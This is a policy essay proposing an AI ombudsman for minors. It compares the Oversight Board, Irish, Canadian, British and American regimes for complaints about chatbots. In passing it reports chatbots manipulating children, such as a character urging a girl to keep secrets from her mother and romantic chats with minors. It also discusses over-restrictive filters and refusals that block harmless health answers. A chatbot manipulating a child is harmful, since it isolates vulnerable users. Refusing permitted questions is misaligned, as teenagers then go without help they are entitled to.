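Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018 so that executives would not be alone in making the hardest decisions about users' posts. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts. It can also recommend policy changes, and Meta must respond to them within 60 days, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

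The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* puts Meta's implementation rate at 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The true figure is probably lower, because the Board's annual report for 2024, which gives almost the same percentage, counts work in progress and anything Meta said it was already doing. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Of the 89 recommendations Meta lists in an appendix on the second half of that year, 21 (24%) are complete, 49 are in progress, 17 are long term and two have no further updates, though the list probably omits many that Meta finished earlier.

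The labels can also hide a refusal. In Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, "no further updates" covers both recommendations that Meta has rejected and ones it thinks it had already met. To get around this, the Board assesses implementation itself. Its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists seven categories, including one for cases where Meta reports success but has published nothing to demonstrate it.

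Some recommendations had measurable effects. After the Board objected to Meta's removal of an Iranian protest slogan, posts containing it rose by 29% on the same Instagram pages and accounts. An AI ombudsman could check its results more directly by running the same test conversations before and after a company made a change.

The Board's power over single posts would be almost useless for chatbots, because the child has already read a chatbot's message by the time an ombudsman condemns it. When Meta wrongly deletes a post, by contrast, restoring it repairs most of the damage.

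The Board also depends on Meta's continuing goodwill. Meta gave it $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022, and in 2024 promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost. In 2026 Meta added $13 million. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza welcomed this as securing the Board's work through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, might end funding after 2028, and was sending the Board fewer cases. The money is in a trust that Meta cannot revoke, so what it has already paid is protected, but future payments are not guaranteed. The Board admits that it never gets as much access as it would like, and no other platform has joined it.

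The Oversight Board's *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds* asked for evidence on how companies should protect teenagers without denying them information, privacy and free expression. Comments closed on 2 June 2026 and the outcome was still pending, according to the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). The Board plans to publish a white paper of guidance for the industry, which chatbot companies could ignore. In response to the call for evidence, the Digital Rights Foundation's *Oversight Board Comment Submission* (2026) asked for companies to be required to commission independent safety tests in the languages children use. The Board can recommend such tests, but only a government can require them.

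### When chatbot companies changed without an order

Chatbot companies have made large changes that no court or regulator had ordered. Publicity had its clearest effect at Meta. Its legal, policy and technology staff and its chief ethicist had all approved rules that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those rules only after Reuters asked about them, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm*. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation and a letter from 44 state attorneys general, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, came later, after Reuters published its story.

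An ombudsman who demanded the same document could have had the same effect. But deleting a paragraph from a rulebook takes little effort, and Meta did not publish the new version. Meta made more substantial promises once politicians were involved. It undertook to stop its chatbots flirting with minors, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes, and later suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, according to an update to Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). The parental oversight it promised took longer. The Meta AI app did not start showing parents the topics their children raised until October 2026, and it did not show them the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

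Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. Megan Garcia had sued it a year earlier, so her lawsuit was evidently not enough by itself. By then other families had also sued, the Federal Trade Commission had sent its questions, and eSafety had issued a legal notice. The day before the announcement, senators had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors. The company mentioned news reports and regulators' questions in explaining the decision. Expected legislation probably mattered at least as much, because a company that might soon have to exclude children loses less by doing it early and gets credit for it.

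The timing of OpenAI's parental controls suggests that a lawsuit prompted them. Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025, and OpenAI announced the controls a week later and released them at the end of September. A week is little time to plan such controls, though, so the company may already have been working on them. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the lawsuit's legal pressure from that of its publicity, because newspapers around the world quoted the messages in the complaint. An ombudsman could generate some of that publicity, but not the threat of damages. Later tests of the alerts to parents showed that the controls were not a complete remedy.

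ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, had more causes than any of the others. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represents bereaved families, credited mounting public pressure (So, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and the GUARD Act had passed a Senate committee unanimously that spring (Tech Oversight Project, *Youth Online Safety*). OpenAI had been trying to influence future rules since at least November 2025, when it offered policymakers its own safety plan as a starting point (MLex, *OpenAI sets out global ‘teen safety blueprint’ for AI providers, policy makers*, 2025).

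OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since a version that helps with homework and reassures parents is easier to sell to schools. Its head of youth well-being gave a better reason in Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026), which was to avoid repeating the mistakes of earlier companies. Both could be true, but a company acting voluntarily also chooses which protections to include. Brendan Bouffard of the children's group Fairplay objected that the teenage version did not limit long-term memory by default, so parents had to limit it themselves.

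Publicity alone seems able to get a company to withdraw something indefensible. In the three larger changes, the companies also faced lawsuits and the prospect of new laws, and nobody can say how much each contributed. An ombudsman could better inform such pressure by giving senators and judges findings based on the company's own records. Those findings are unlikely to work without pressure from legislators or courts. JCOTS reviewed the companies' conduct, concluded that they had not shown enough voluntary commitment to safety, and therefore recommended legislation.

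One advantage of voluntary changes over orders is that they can cross borders. Meta suspended its characters for teenagers globally. But when it settled a case in California in August 2026, the measures it had to take applied only to users in the United States, as the Oversight Board's *Teen Safety Online cannot become a Two-Tier System* (2026) points out. A small country's ombudsman could therefore help children elsewhere if a company preferred to run one version of its product. However, a company can also respond to criticism by excluding teenagers completely, which may be right for a companion app but would be a loss with a general chatbot that helps them study.

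### What could take the place of a penalty

The simplest addition is a duty to respond. The ombudsman would publish a recommendation, and within 60 days the company would have to accept it with a completion date, propose an alternative, or refuse and give reasons. The US transportation secretary already has to respond to National Transportation Safety Board recommendations within 90 days. A court could penalize a company for failing to respond, but not for refusing to change its product. This would provide a little of the accountability that parliament imposes on public bodies, because someone at the company would have to sign the refusal.

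Companies could reply to recommendations without carrying them out. Meta has met its obligation to respond for years while using labels that make it hard to tell whether it refused a recommendation or followed it. The ombudsman should therefore decide for itself when a recommendation is complete, as the NTSB does, and test the chatbot before closing the recommendation. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, closing one usually takes several years. A chatbot may change repeatedly in that time, so the ombudsman would need to retest every major release.

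Binding awards would give families more, because the ombudsman could order a company to pay for a child's therapy, for example, without the family having to sue. But companies would then contest every case in which the child had been unhappy before using the chatbot. They would want hearings, expert witnesses and a right of appeal, so a 14-year-old would face something much more like a trial. Staff would also have less reason to talk freely to an office that could make their employer pay, so such conversations would probably be rarer. At the NTSB, conversations with investigators led to some of the 356 safety improvements that it recorded in 2025 but had not formally recommended.

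That risk is easy to exaggerate, since the Financial Ombudsman Service works well, but that service handles losses it can calculate and firms that need a licence. An AI ombudsman should leave compensation for serious harm to the courts, at least at first. It could reasonably have the power to order subscription refunds, because the sums are small and a refund doesn't require proof of what caused a child's depression.

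The ombudsman would have better leverage if it could refer cases to a regulator that can order changes or impose fines. It could do so when a company refused a serious recommendation or failed to carry it out. This would give companies a reason to take the ombudsman seriously while keeping investigation separate from punishment, as in aviation.

Companies would object that the ombudsman was now helping to build cases against them, and that their engineers could no longer speak openly to it. The objection is fair, but the ombudsman could partly meet it by giving the regulator its findings, test results and company documents, but not its interviews with staff, whom the regulator can question under its own powers. The regulator should have to publish its reply by a deadline, because otherwise referrals could go unanswered for as long as some of the NTSB's recommendations have. The ombudsman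 should refer only a minority of complaints, because companies would stop taking the threat of referral seriously if it were made every week. The threat would also have no force in a country where no regulator can order a chatbot company to change its product.

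## Powers that existing and proposed laws give over chatbots

Ireland's children's ombudsman already has some power over AI systems. In November 2024 it became one of nine Irish authorities that protect fundamental rights and can see certain technical company documents under Article 77 of the EU AI Act. It is probably the closest existing thing to an AI ombudsman for minors, although its right to see these documents seldom covers chatbots.

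### Ireland's Article 77 powers

The Ombudsman for Children's Office explained its powers in its April 2026 submission on Ireland's AI bill, which was then a general scheme, the outline that comes before a full draft. The office can request the documentation that a company has to keep about a high-risk AI system, such as its risk assessments and descriptions of its training data, without waiting for a complaint. It must review these documents before it can ask for a test. If they are inadequate, it can send a reasoned request for a test to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act for that class of product. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the ombudsman closely.

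These steps would suit a chatbot investigation fairly well. Suppose a company's documents showed that it had tested its chatbot characters for sexual content but never for encouraging secrecy. The ombudsman could ask the authority to replay a typical conversation 6,000 times and count the messages that urged a child to keep things from her parents. The ombudsman would need to know which test to request, but the authority would run it.

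However, the AI Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their purpose, and most chatbots fall into a "limited risk" category instead, where the main duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A system that grades pupils' essays is high-risk, but a companion chatbot used by the same pupils usually isn't. Software that infers emotions counts as high-risk if it analyses a voice or face, but not if it analyses text. The ombudsman's powers could therefore cover a companion app that judged a girl's mood from her voice, but not one that judged it from her messages.

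The AI Act also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot could in principle break that rule, but showing that it had would require the company's records, which the ombudsman can demand only if the chatbot is high-risk.

The remit of an ordinary children's ombudsman depends on which organisation is involved. Once a school is within the remit, the office can look at its transport, discipline and handling of a disabled pupil's equipment without first having to establish what type of product each one is.

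The draft Irish scheme did not clearly require regulators to tell Article 77 bodies about serious incidents. The office asked the parliamentary committee examining the scheme for a firm duty to notify them, a deadline that reflected the likely impact on children, and minimum contents for each notice. It also asked for access to the technical experts at Ireland's planned AI Office, a programme of support, and a seat in the forum where the regulators would cooperate.

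The scheme also provided no extra funding, although the office expected to need lawyers, technical training and staff to deal with regulators in several sectors. The office warned that without expertise it might not recognise the significance of the documents it received.

The office also asked the government to review the decision not to treat chatbots as high-risk for children. Reclassifying them would help the office more than any of its other requests, because its existing powers would then cover the products children actually use. The office also wanted age verification for chatbots until companies design them to be safe for children.

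In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 77 so that a rights body would request documents from the market surveillance authority, which would obtain them from the company if it did not already have them. A small office would not have to pursue a company in California, but it would depend on the authority for the documents as well as the test.

### The EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law specifically about children. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain social networks and video platforms, and would protect minors from risky AI systems. It would put duties on both companion and general chatbots, and Article 34(2) would have the AI Act's authorities supervise them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to it.

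If they do, regulators will have rules to enforce against the chatbots that the AI Act mostly leaves unregulated. The children's ombudsman would still need a further right to see any safety records that a chatbot company kept under the KIDS Act, because its Article 77 powers concern high-risk systems and documents kept under the AI Act.

The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority uses complaints to guide its inspections and does not have to decide each one. A 14-year-old who complained about a chatbot app would be writing to a product regulator, which might investigate the app without telling her what it found.

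On the day of the announcement, the Ombudsman for Children's Office called for independent audits, strong enforcement and an assessment of the effects on children's rights before any product is released. It also wanted recommendation algorithms disabled for children. It did not ask for a role in enforcing the law, perhaps because it was still waiting for funding for the work it was given in 2024.

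### Canada's ombudsperson

Canada's government went further than Ireland's by proposing a separate internet ombudsman, but later dropped the idea. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024) would have created a Digital Safety Ombudsperson alongside a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* described the ombudsperson as a resource and advocate for users and victims.

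The ombudsperson would have had weaker powers than the title suggests. The office could have gathered and published information and directed people to help, but it could not have demanded a document, decided a complaint or questioned anyone under oath. It would have covered social media but not chatbots. The cabinet would have appointed the ombudsperson "during pleasure", meaning it could have dismissed the holder at any time without giving a reason. In Ireland, by contrast, parliament has to vote before anyone can remove the children's ombudsman.

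The Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested a similar AI ombudsman for Britain a year earlier. Such an office can help a parent who doesn't know where to turn, but it can't find out whether a filter was on when a chatbot sent a child a particular message.

Bill C-63 lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced a replacement, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which has no ombudsperson. Section 15 gives the Digital Safety Commission the work that Bill C-63 gave the ombudsperson, in almost the same words, including supporting users, gathering the views of victims and "advocating for the public interest".

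The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is simplicity, since the new bill also drops a third body that would have supplied staff to the other two.

### What the Canadian commission could do

Bill C-34 covers chatbots. Section 53 would require companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot will use manipulative techniques to create an emotional attachment that may encourage a user to withdraw socially. If the bill had become law and the mother in the earlier example lived in Canada, section 53 would arguably cover the message her 14-year-old daughter received, "Your mum wouldn't understand", because the character was urging a lonely girl to keep secrets from her mother.

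The girl could flag the message to the company, which would have to acknowledge the flag. The company would not have to tell her what it did next, although the bill would require social media companies to do so when users flag harmful posts. Every regulated chatbot company would also have to provide a "resource person", whom she could contact and who could direct her to the Commission.

She or her mother could make a submission to the Commission, but not a formal complaint about the chatbot. The bill's complaint procedure covers only two kinds of material on social media: content that sexually victimises a child or survivor, and intimate images shared without consent. The Commission has to assess those complaints and, unless it dismisses them, reach a decision. It would not have to act on the mother's submission.

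The Commission could publish information about submissions only if it concealed which service they concerned, so parents could learn that many people had complained about companion chatbots but not which ones. It could name a company after finding that the company had broken the law, but by then a child might have been using the app for another year.

If the Commission decided to investigate, it would have nearly every power an AI ombudsman would need, and several an ombudsman would lack. It could summon people to testify under oath and produce documents, as a senior court can. Its inspectors could demand information and, with a warrant, enter a company's premises in person or remotely. Companies would have to keep the records needed to show whether they were complying, and a regulation could require them to keep old versions of their models and instructions.

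The bill does not expressly give the Commission power to order a company to replay a conversation. The Commission might achieve the same result indirectly, because an inspector could use a company's computers to examine information on them, and the Commission could order the company to take steps to comply. A clear power to require tests would avoid a dispute over whether the bill allows this.

The Commission could order a company to change its product and fine it up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of C$20 billion, the maximum would be C$600 million. Disobeying an order could cost up to 5% of revenue or C$20 million. A company has a defence if it can show due diligence, meaning that it took proper care to prevent the violation. This defence suits chatbots because their output is partly random.

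The bill has gaps that an AI ombudsman should avoid. It automatically covers only chatbots with a "significant number of users", a threshold that the cabinet would set later. It covers smaller ones only if the cabinet designates them as a significant risk. Small companion apps can still be dangerous, and a seven-person company such as Nomi, one of the firms Australia's regulator questioned, might stay outside the law until someone had been hurt.

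The other gap is in privacy. A child's chat log should be confidential whatever the company promised, but the bill treats a user's conversations as confidential if the Commission is satisfied that the company had agreed with the user to keep them confidential. A child's protection therefore depends partly on terms the company wrote, much as it does in an American bankruptcy.

### How independent the commission would be

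Members of the Canadian commission would be harder to remove than the ombudsperson in the 2024 bill. They would serve terms of up to five years, and the cabinet could remove them only for cause. But OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, told MPs in November that the commission would still be structurally less independent than the country's Privacy Commissioner (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). The group wanted MPs from all parties to vet the nominees.

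Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, is more worried about how much power would be concentrated in the Commission. It could hold hearings in private and would not have to follow the legal rules of evidence (Geist, 2026). Until the cabinet appointed the other members, the chair alone could exercise all its powers. Private hearings could be very valuable to a teenager who had to talk about self-harm, but it is hard to defend giving one person the power to set the rules, investigate companies and fine them.

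It will be some time before the bill affects any chatbot. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 the bill was before the heritage committee of the House of Commons, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. The government has a majority and can decide which amendments to accept. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), an opposition MP cited a government estimate that the Commission would need another 12 to 18 months or more to start work after the bill passes. A girl who was 14 when the government introduced the bill could be 17 before the Commission could act on her submission.

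### Britain's rejected ombudsman

In December 2021, a British parliamentary committee examining the draft of what became the Online Safety Act recommended an online safety ombudsman. The ombudsman would have considered complaints against higher-risk services when a company's own procedures had failed and someone had suffered significant, demonstrable harm. This included harm to freedom of expression, so people whose posts a company had wrongly removed could also have complained.

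The government refused in March 2022. It argued that ombudsmen were relatively untested for non-financial harm, that one might discourage companies from taking responsibility for their users, and that introducing one alongside a new regulatory system would burden companies and confuse the public.

The argument about non-financial harm is weak for children, because children's ombudsmen deal almost entirely with that kind of harm. Zach, the boy in the Irish case, got his trained assistant back without anyone calculating what that was worth to him. The argument about timing was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because the regulator, Ofcom, has since put much of the system in place.

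Ofcom can demand information from companies, require them to carry out tests and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It does not decide individual complaints. Some organisations can bring it a "super-complaint" about a widespread problem. This would suit a charity that had heard similar accounts from many families, but it would not give any of those families an answer about their own child.

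If a child dies, however, a coroner investigating the death can ask Ofcom to obtain information from a regulated service about the child's use of it. Families whose children are alive have no equivalent. The coroner's route is very close to the evidence power proposed for an AI ombudsman, and it shows that a public body can examine one child's records for a limited purpose without the family having to sue.

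In February 2026 the British government promised to make all AI chatbots comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. At the time, the Act covered a chatbot mainly if it let users share content with one another or searched other websites. The extended duties would cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain. They would probably not cover one that told a girl to keep their conversations secret, because that message is not illegal.

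### American alternatives

The United States has no national office of this kind. New York City's proposed AI oversight office would cover only that city. States have mostly relied on lawsuits. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, lets people sue if a violation injures them. From July 2027, the law will require companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

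Those reports will be useful to researchers, who have few such figures, but they won't help a parent establish whether the company should have referred a particular child. The family would need a lawyer for that, and might struggle to find one willing to take a case about emotional dependence.

### The powers compared

The table compares the powers of the main offices as they would apply to chatbots. The Canadian columns describe bills that have not become law.

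| | Irish children's ombudsman under Article 77 | Canadian ombudsperson, 2024 bill | Canadian commission, 2026 bill | Ofcom | Proposed AI ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about chatbots | Only when a public service's use of AI affects a child | None; could advise social media users | Accepts submissions but need not decide them | Does not decide individual complaints | Investigates them |
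| Compelled evidence | Documents about high-risk systems | None | Documents, data and sworn testimony | Documents, data and answers | Chat logs, software versions, tests and answers |
| Testing | Can request a test of a high-risk system | None | No express power to order a test | Can require a company to carry out tests | Can require a replay |
| Orders | None | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Fines | None | None | Up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue, and more for disobeying an order | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue | None |
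| Independence | Parliament votes on appointment and removal | Cabinet could dismiss at any time | Cabinet appoints but needs cause to remove | Ministers appoint the chair | Parliament would vote on appointment and removal |

No existing or proposed office would both investigate a child's complaint about a chatbot and have the power to demand the evidence needed to resolve it. The regulators can demand evidence but can ignore the complaint, while the Canadian ombudsperson would have heard people's complaints but couldn't have found out what had happened to them. A children's ombudsman does both for complaints about schools. When Zach wrote to the Irish office, the same people read his letter and questioned the school.

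The comparison also fails here, though for a political reason that a parliament could fix. Governments have treated chatbot harm as a product safety issue, and complaints mostly as a way to find faults. A children's ombudsman treats a complaint as the child's own and owes the child an answer.

### Whether a new office would duplicate the regulator

The best argument against an AI ombudsman is that a regulator could do everything the ombudsman would do. The Canadian commission would have stronger powers than the ombudsman, and Parliament could add a right of complaint about chatbots to Bill C-34 by amending a few sections. A second office would ask companies for the same documents, compete for the same engineers, and leave parents unsure which office to contact.

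Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University who has advised the Canadian government on online harms, favours a strong regulator. In *Four things to watch out for in the Online Harms Act 2.0*, he argues that the regulator should be a standalone body, free to hire outside normal civil service grades, because neither a government department nor an existing regulator has the right skills and culture. He recalls that OpenAI's software flagged conversations by the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees argued for referring the case, but the company's leaders decided that it did not meet their threshold, and no Canadian authority had the standing to ask why.

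An AI ombudsman for minors might not have had that standing either, unless the case involved someone under 18. A general regulator would have had it, which is a reason to set up the regulator first.

Even so, a regulator that also acts as the children's advocate has roles that can conflict. Under Bill C-34, the same Commission would support a girl who had been harmed, advocate for the public interest, decide whether the company had broken the law and set the fine. The company could reasonably question whether a body that had spent months helping the girl could judge the case impartially. The girl might also find the Commission distant, because it would need to protect its reputation for impartiality.

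A regulator also has to choose its cases. When there are hundreds of possible violations, it will sensibly pursue those that affect the most people, and one child's unusual complaint will rarely be among them. The Canadian commission may be especially busy, because another proposed government bill, C-36, would move responsibility for private-sector privacy law to it from the Privacy Commissioner. Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, calls the commission overloaded.

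Finally, somebody has to be able to criticise the regulator, and an ombudsman could. If the Commission received 300 submissions about one companion app and did nothing, it would be unlikely to publish a report condemning itself.

These arguments support a separate office but not necessarily a new one. Ireland already has a children's ombudsman with the power to investigate and staff who can interview children, and some children already know of it. Parliament could extend its remit to chatbots and give it a small technical team, while the regulator ran the tests. This would be quicker than setting up a new office, and parents would not have another office to choose from. Chatbot complaints could crowd out complaints about schools and hospitals, so the new work would need its own budget.

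### The cost

A full regulator is expensive. Owen notes that the costing for Canada's 2024 bill was based on about 330 staff once the new bodies were fully running, and that Ofcom hired around 350 people for online safety. Ofcom's hires included former senior staff from Meta, Microsoft and Google, whom an ordinary civil service salary would not attract.

An ombudsman could be much smaller because it would not write rules, review every company's safety plan or prosecute anyone. The 4,000 complaints a year suggested earlier for Australia would cost about £4.7 million at the Financial Ombudsman Service's £1,174 a case. Chatbot cases would probably cost several times as much at first, since each might involve months of messages and thousands of replays. However, many complaints about the same product could share one technical investigation.

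Companies could fund an ombudsman through an arrangement like the one in Bill C-34, which allows the government to recover the Commission's costs from the services the Commission regulates and to exempt companies that can't afford the charge. However, a company that can't afford any safety oversight perhaps shouldn't offer companion chatbots to children.

Expertise is harder to get, so a small country would do better to have the regulator and the ombudsman share a technical team, provided the regulator could not stop the ombudsman from using it.

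### Lawful speech

The objection about speech is harder to answer than the one about cost. The Justice Centre (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that Bill C-34's vague duties on chatbots will encourage companies to censor too much. MediaPolicy.ca describes a related worry that the threat of large fines could lead social media companies to remove lawful posts.

Owen answered that worry at the committee by asking whether anyone has a constitutional right to receive "amplified information". That argument works quite well for social media, where a company can stop promoting a post but leave it up for anyone who looks for it, but it doesn't work for chatbots. If a chatbot refuses to discuss contraception with a 15-year-old, the teenager can't search it for the answer the way they could search for a post that is no longer promoted.

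The text of Bill C-34 partly supports the critics. Social media companies need not take measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression" when they act against harmful content. The corresponding duties on chatbot companies contain no such provision. The Commission would have to consider freedom of expression when it wrote regulations and guidelines, but a cautious company might tighten its filters long before any guidelines appeared.

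Filters also make more mistakes than people expect when the harm they look for is rare. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot would give a dangerous reply in 500 out of a million conversations about health. A filter that catches 99% of those replies and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones would stop 495 dangerous replies and about 20,000 harmless ones. The company might still be right to use it, since a dangerous reply can lead to a death, but some of the blocked harmless replies would be to teenagers who had nobody else to ask.

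The bill's crisis rule raises a similar difficulty. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a service where they can talk to a person. This is a good rule for a teenager in danger, but it could be a bad one for a teenager who writes "I wanted to die last year" while describing a recovery, or who is finally describing the problem and takes the interruption as a rejection. The bill does not specify how long the interruption should last or whether the conversation can resume, so much will depend on the regulations.

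An ombudsman would put less pressure on companies than a regulator would, because it could not fine them. The pressure it did apply would probably all be toward more restriction, because children and parents complain about terrible answers and hardly anyone complains when a chatbot fails to give a useful one. An office that heard only about terrible answers would keep recommending stricter filters and would see each one as an improvement.

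The office should examine both kinds. It should accept complaints about refusals, as the British committee intended in 2021. Whenever it recommends a filter, it should also run perhaps 1,000 ordinary questions about health, sex and family trouble with and without the filter, and publish how many good answers the filter removed. OpenMedia has asked for something similar in Canada. It wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression, and the Commission to explain in writing how it weighed those effects.

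### Useful tools

A broad law can also restrict chatbots that do children a lot of good. Bill C-34 applies to any sufficiently popular chatbot that is "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which describes nearly every general chatbot. This breadth is mostly justified, since teenagers confide in general chatbots too. The government can exempt systems that serve only one specified purpose, but a general chatbot would not qualify.

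Owen suggests that rules for children might limit how much a chatbot remembers between sessions, because a character that recalls everything a child has confided is harder to leave. A ban on memory would also prevent a maths tutoring chatbot from using past lessons to identify that a pupil has been struggling with fractions since September.

Owen answers the general objection by proposing to "regulate the harness, not the model". Legal duties would apply to the products that companies offer the public, but not to research or model development. They would cover a defined list of serious harms, such as suicide and sexual abuse material. This would protect researchers and keep the law away from ordinary homework help. It would also leave out some of the harms in families' complaints that develop more slowly, including dependence and secrecy, which are hard to define without also covering ordinary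 friendly conversation.

An ombudsman has an advantage here because it can make recommendations about one product without writing a rule for all of them. It could advise a companion app to stop its characters from bringing up things a child has told them in confidence when the child tries to leave, without recommending changes to a maths tutor's memory. If the advice was wrong, the company could explain why and the office could withdraw it, which is much easier than amending a law.
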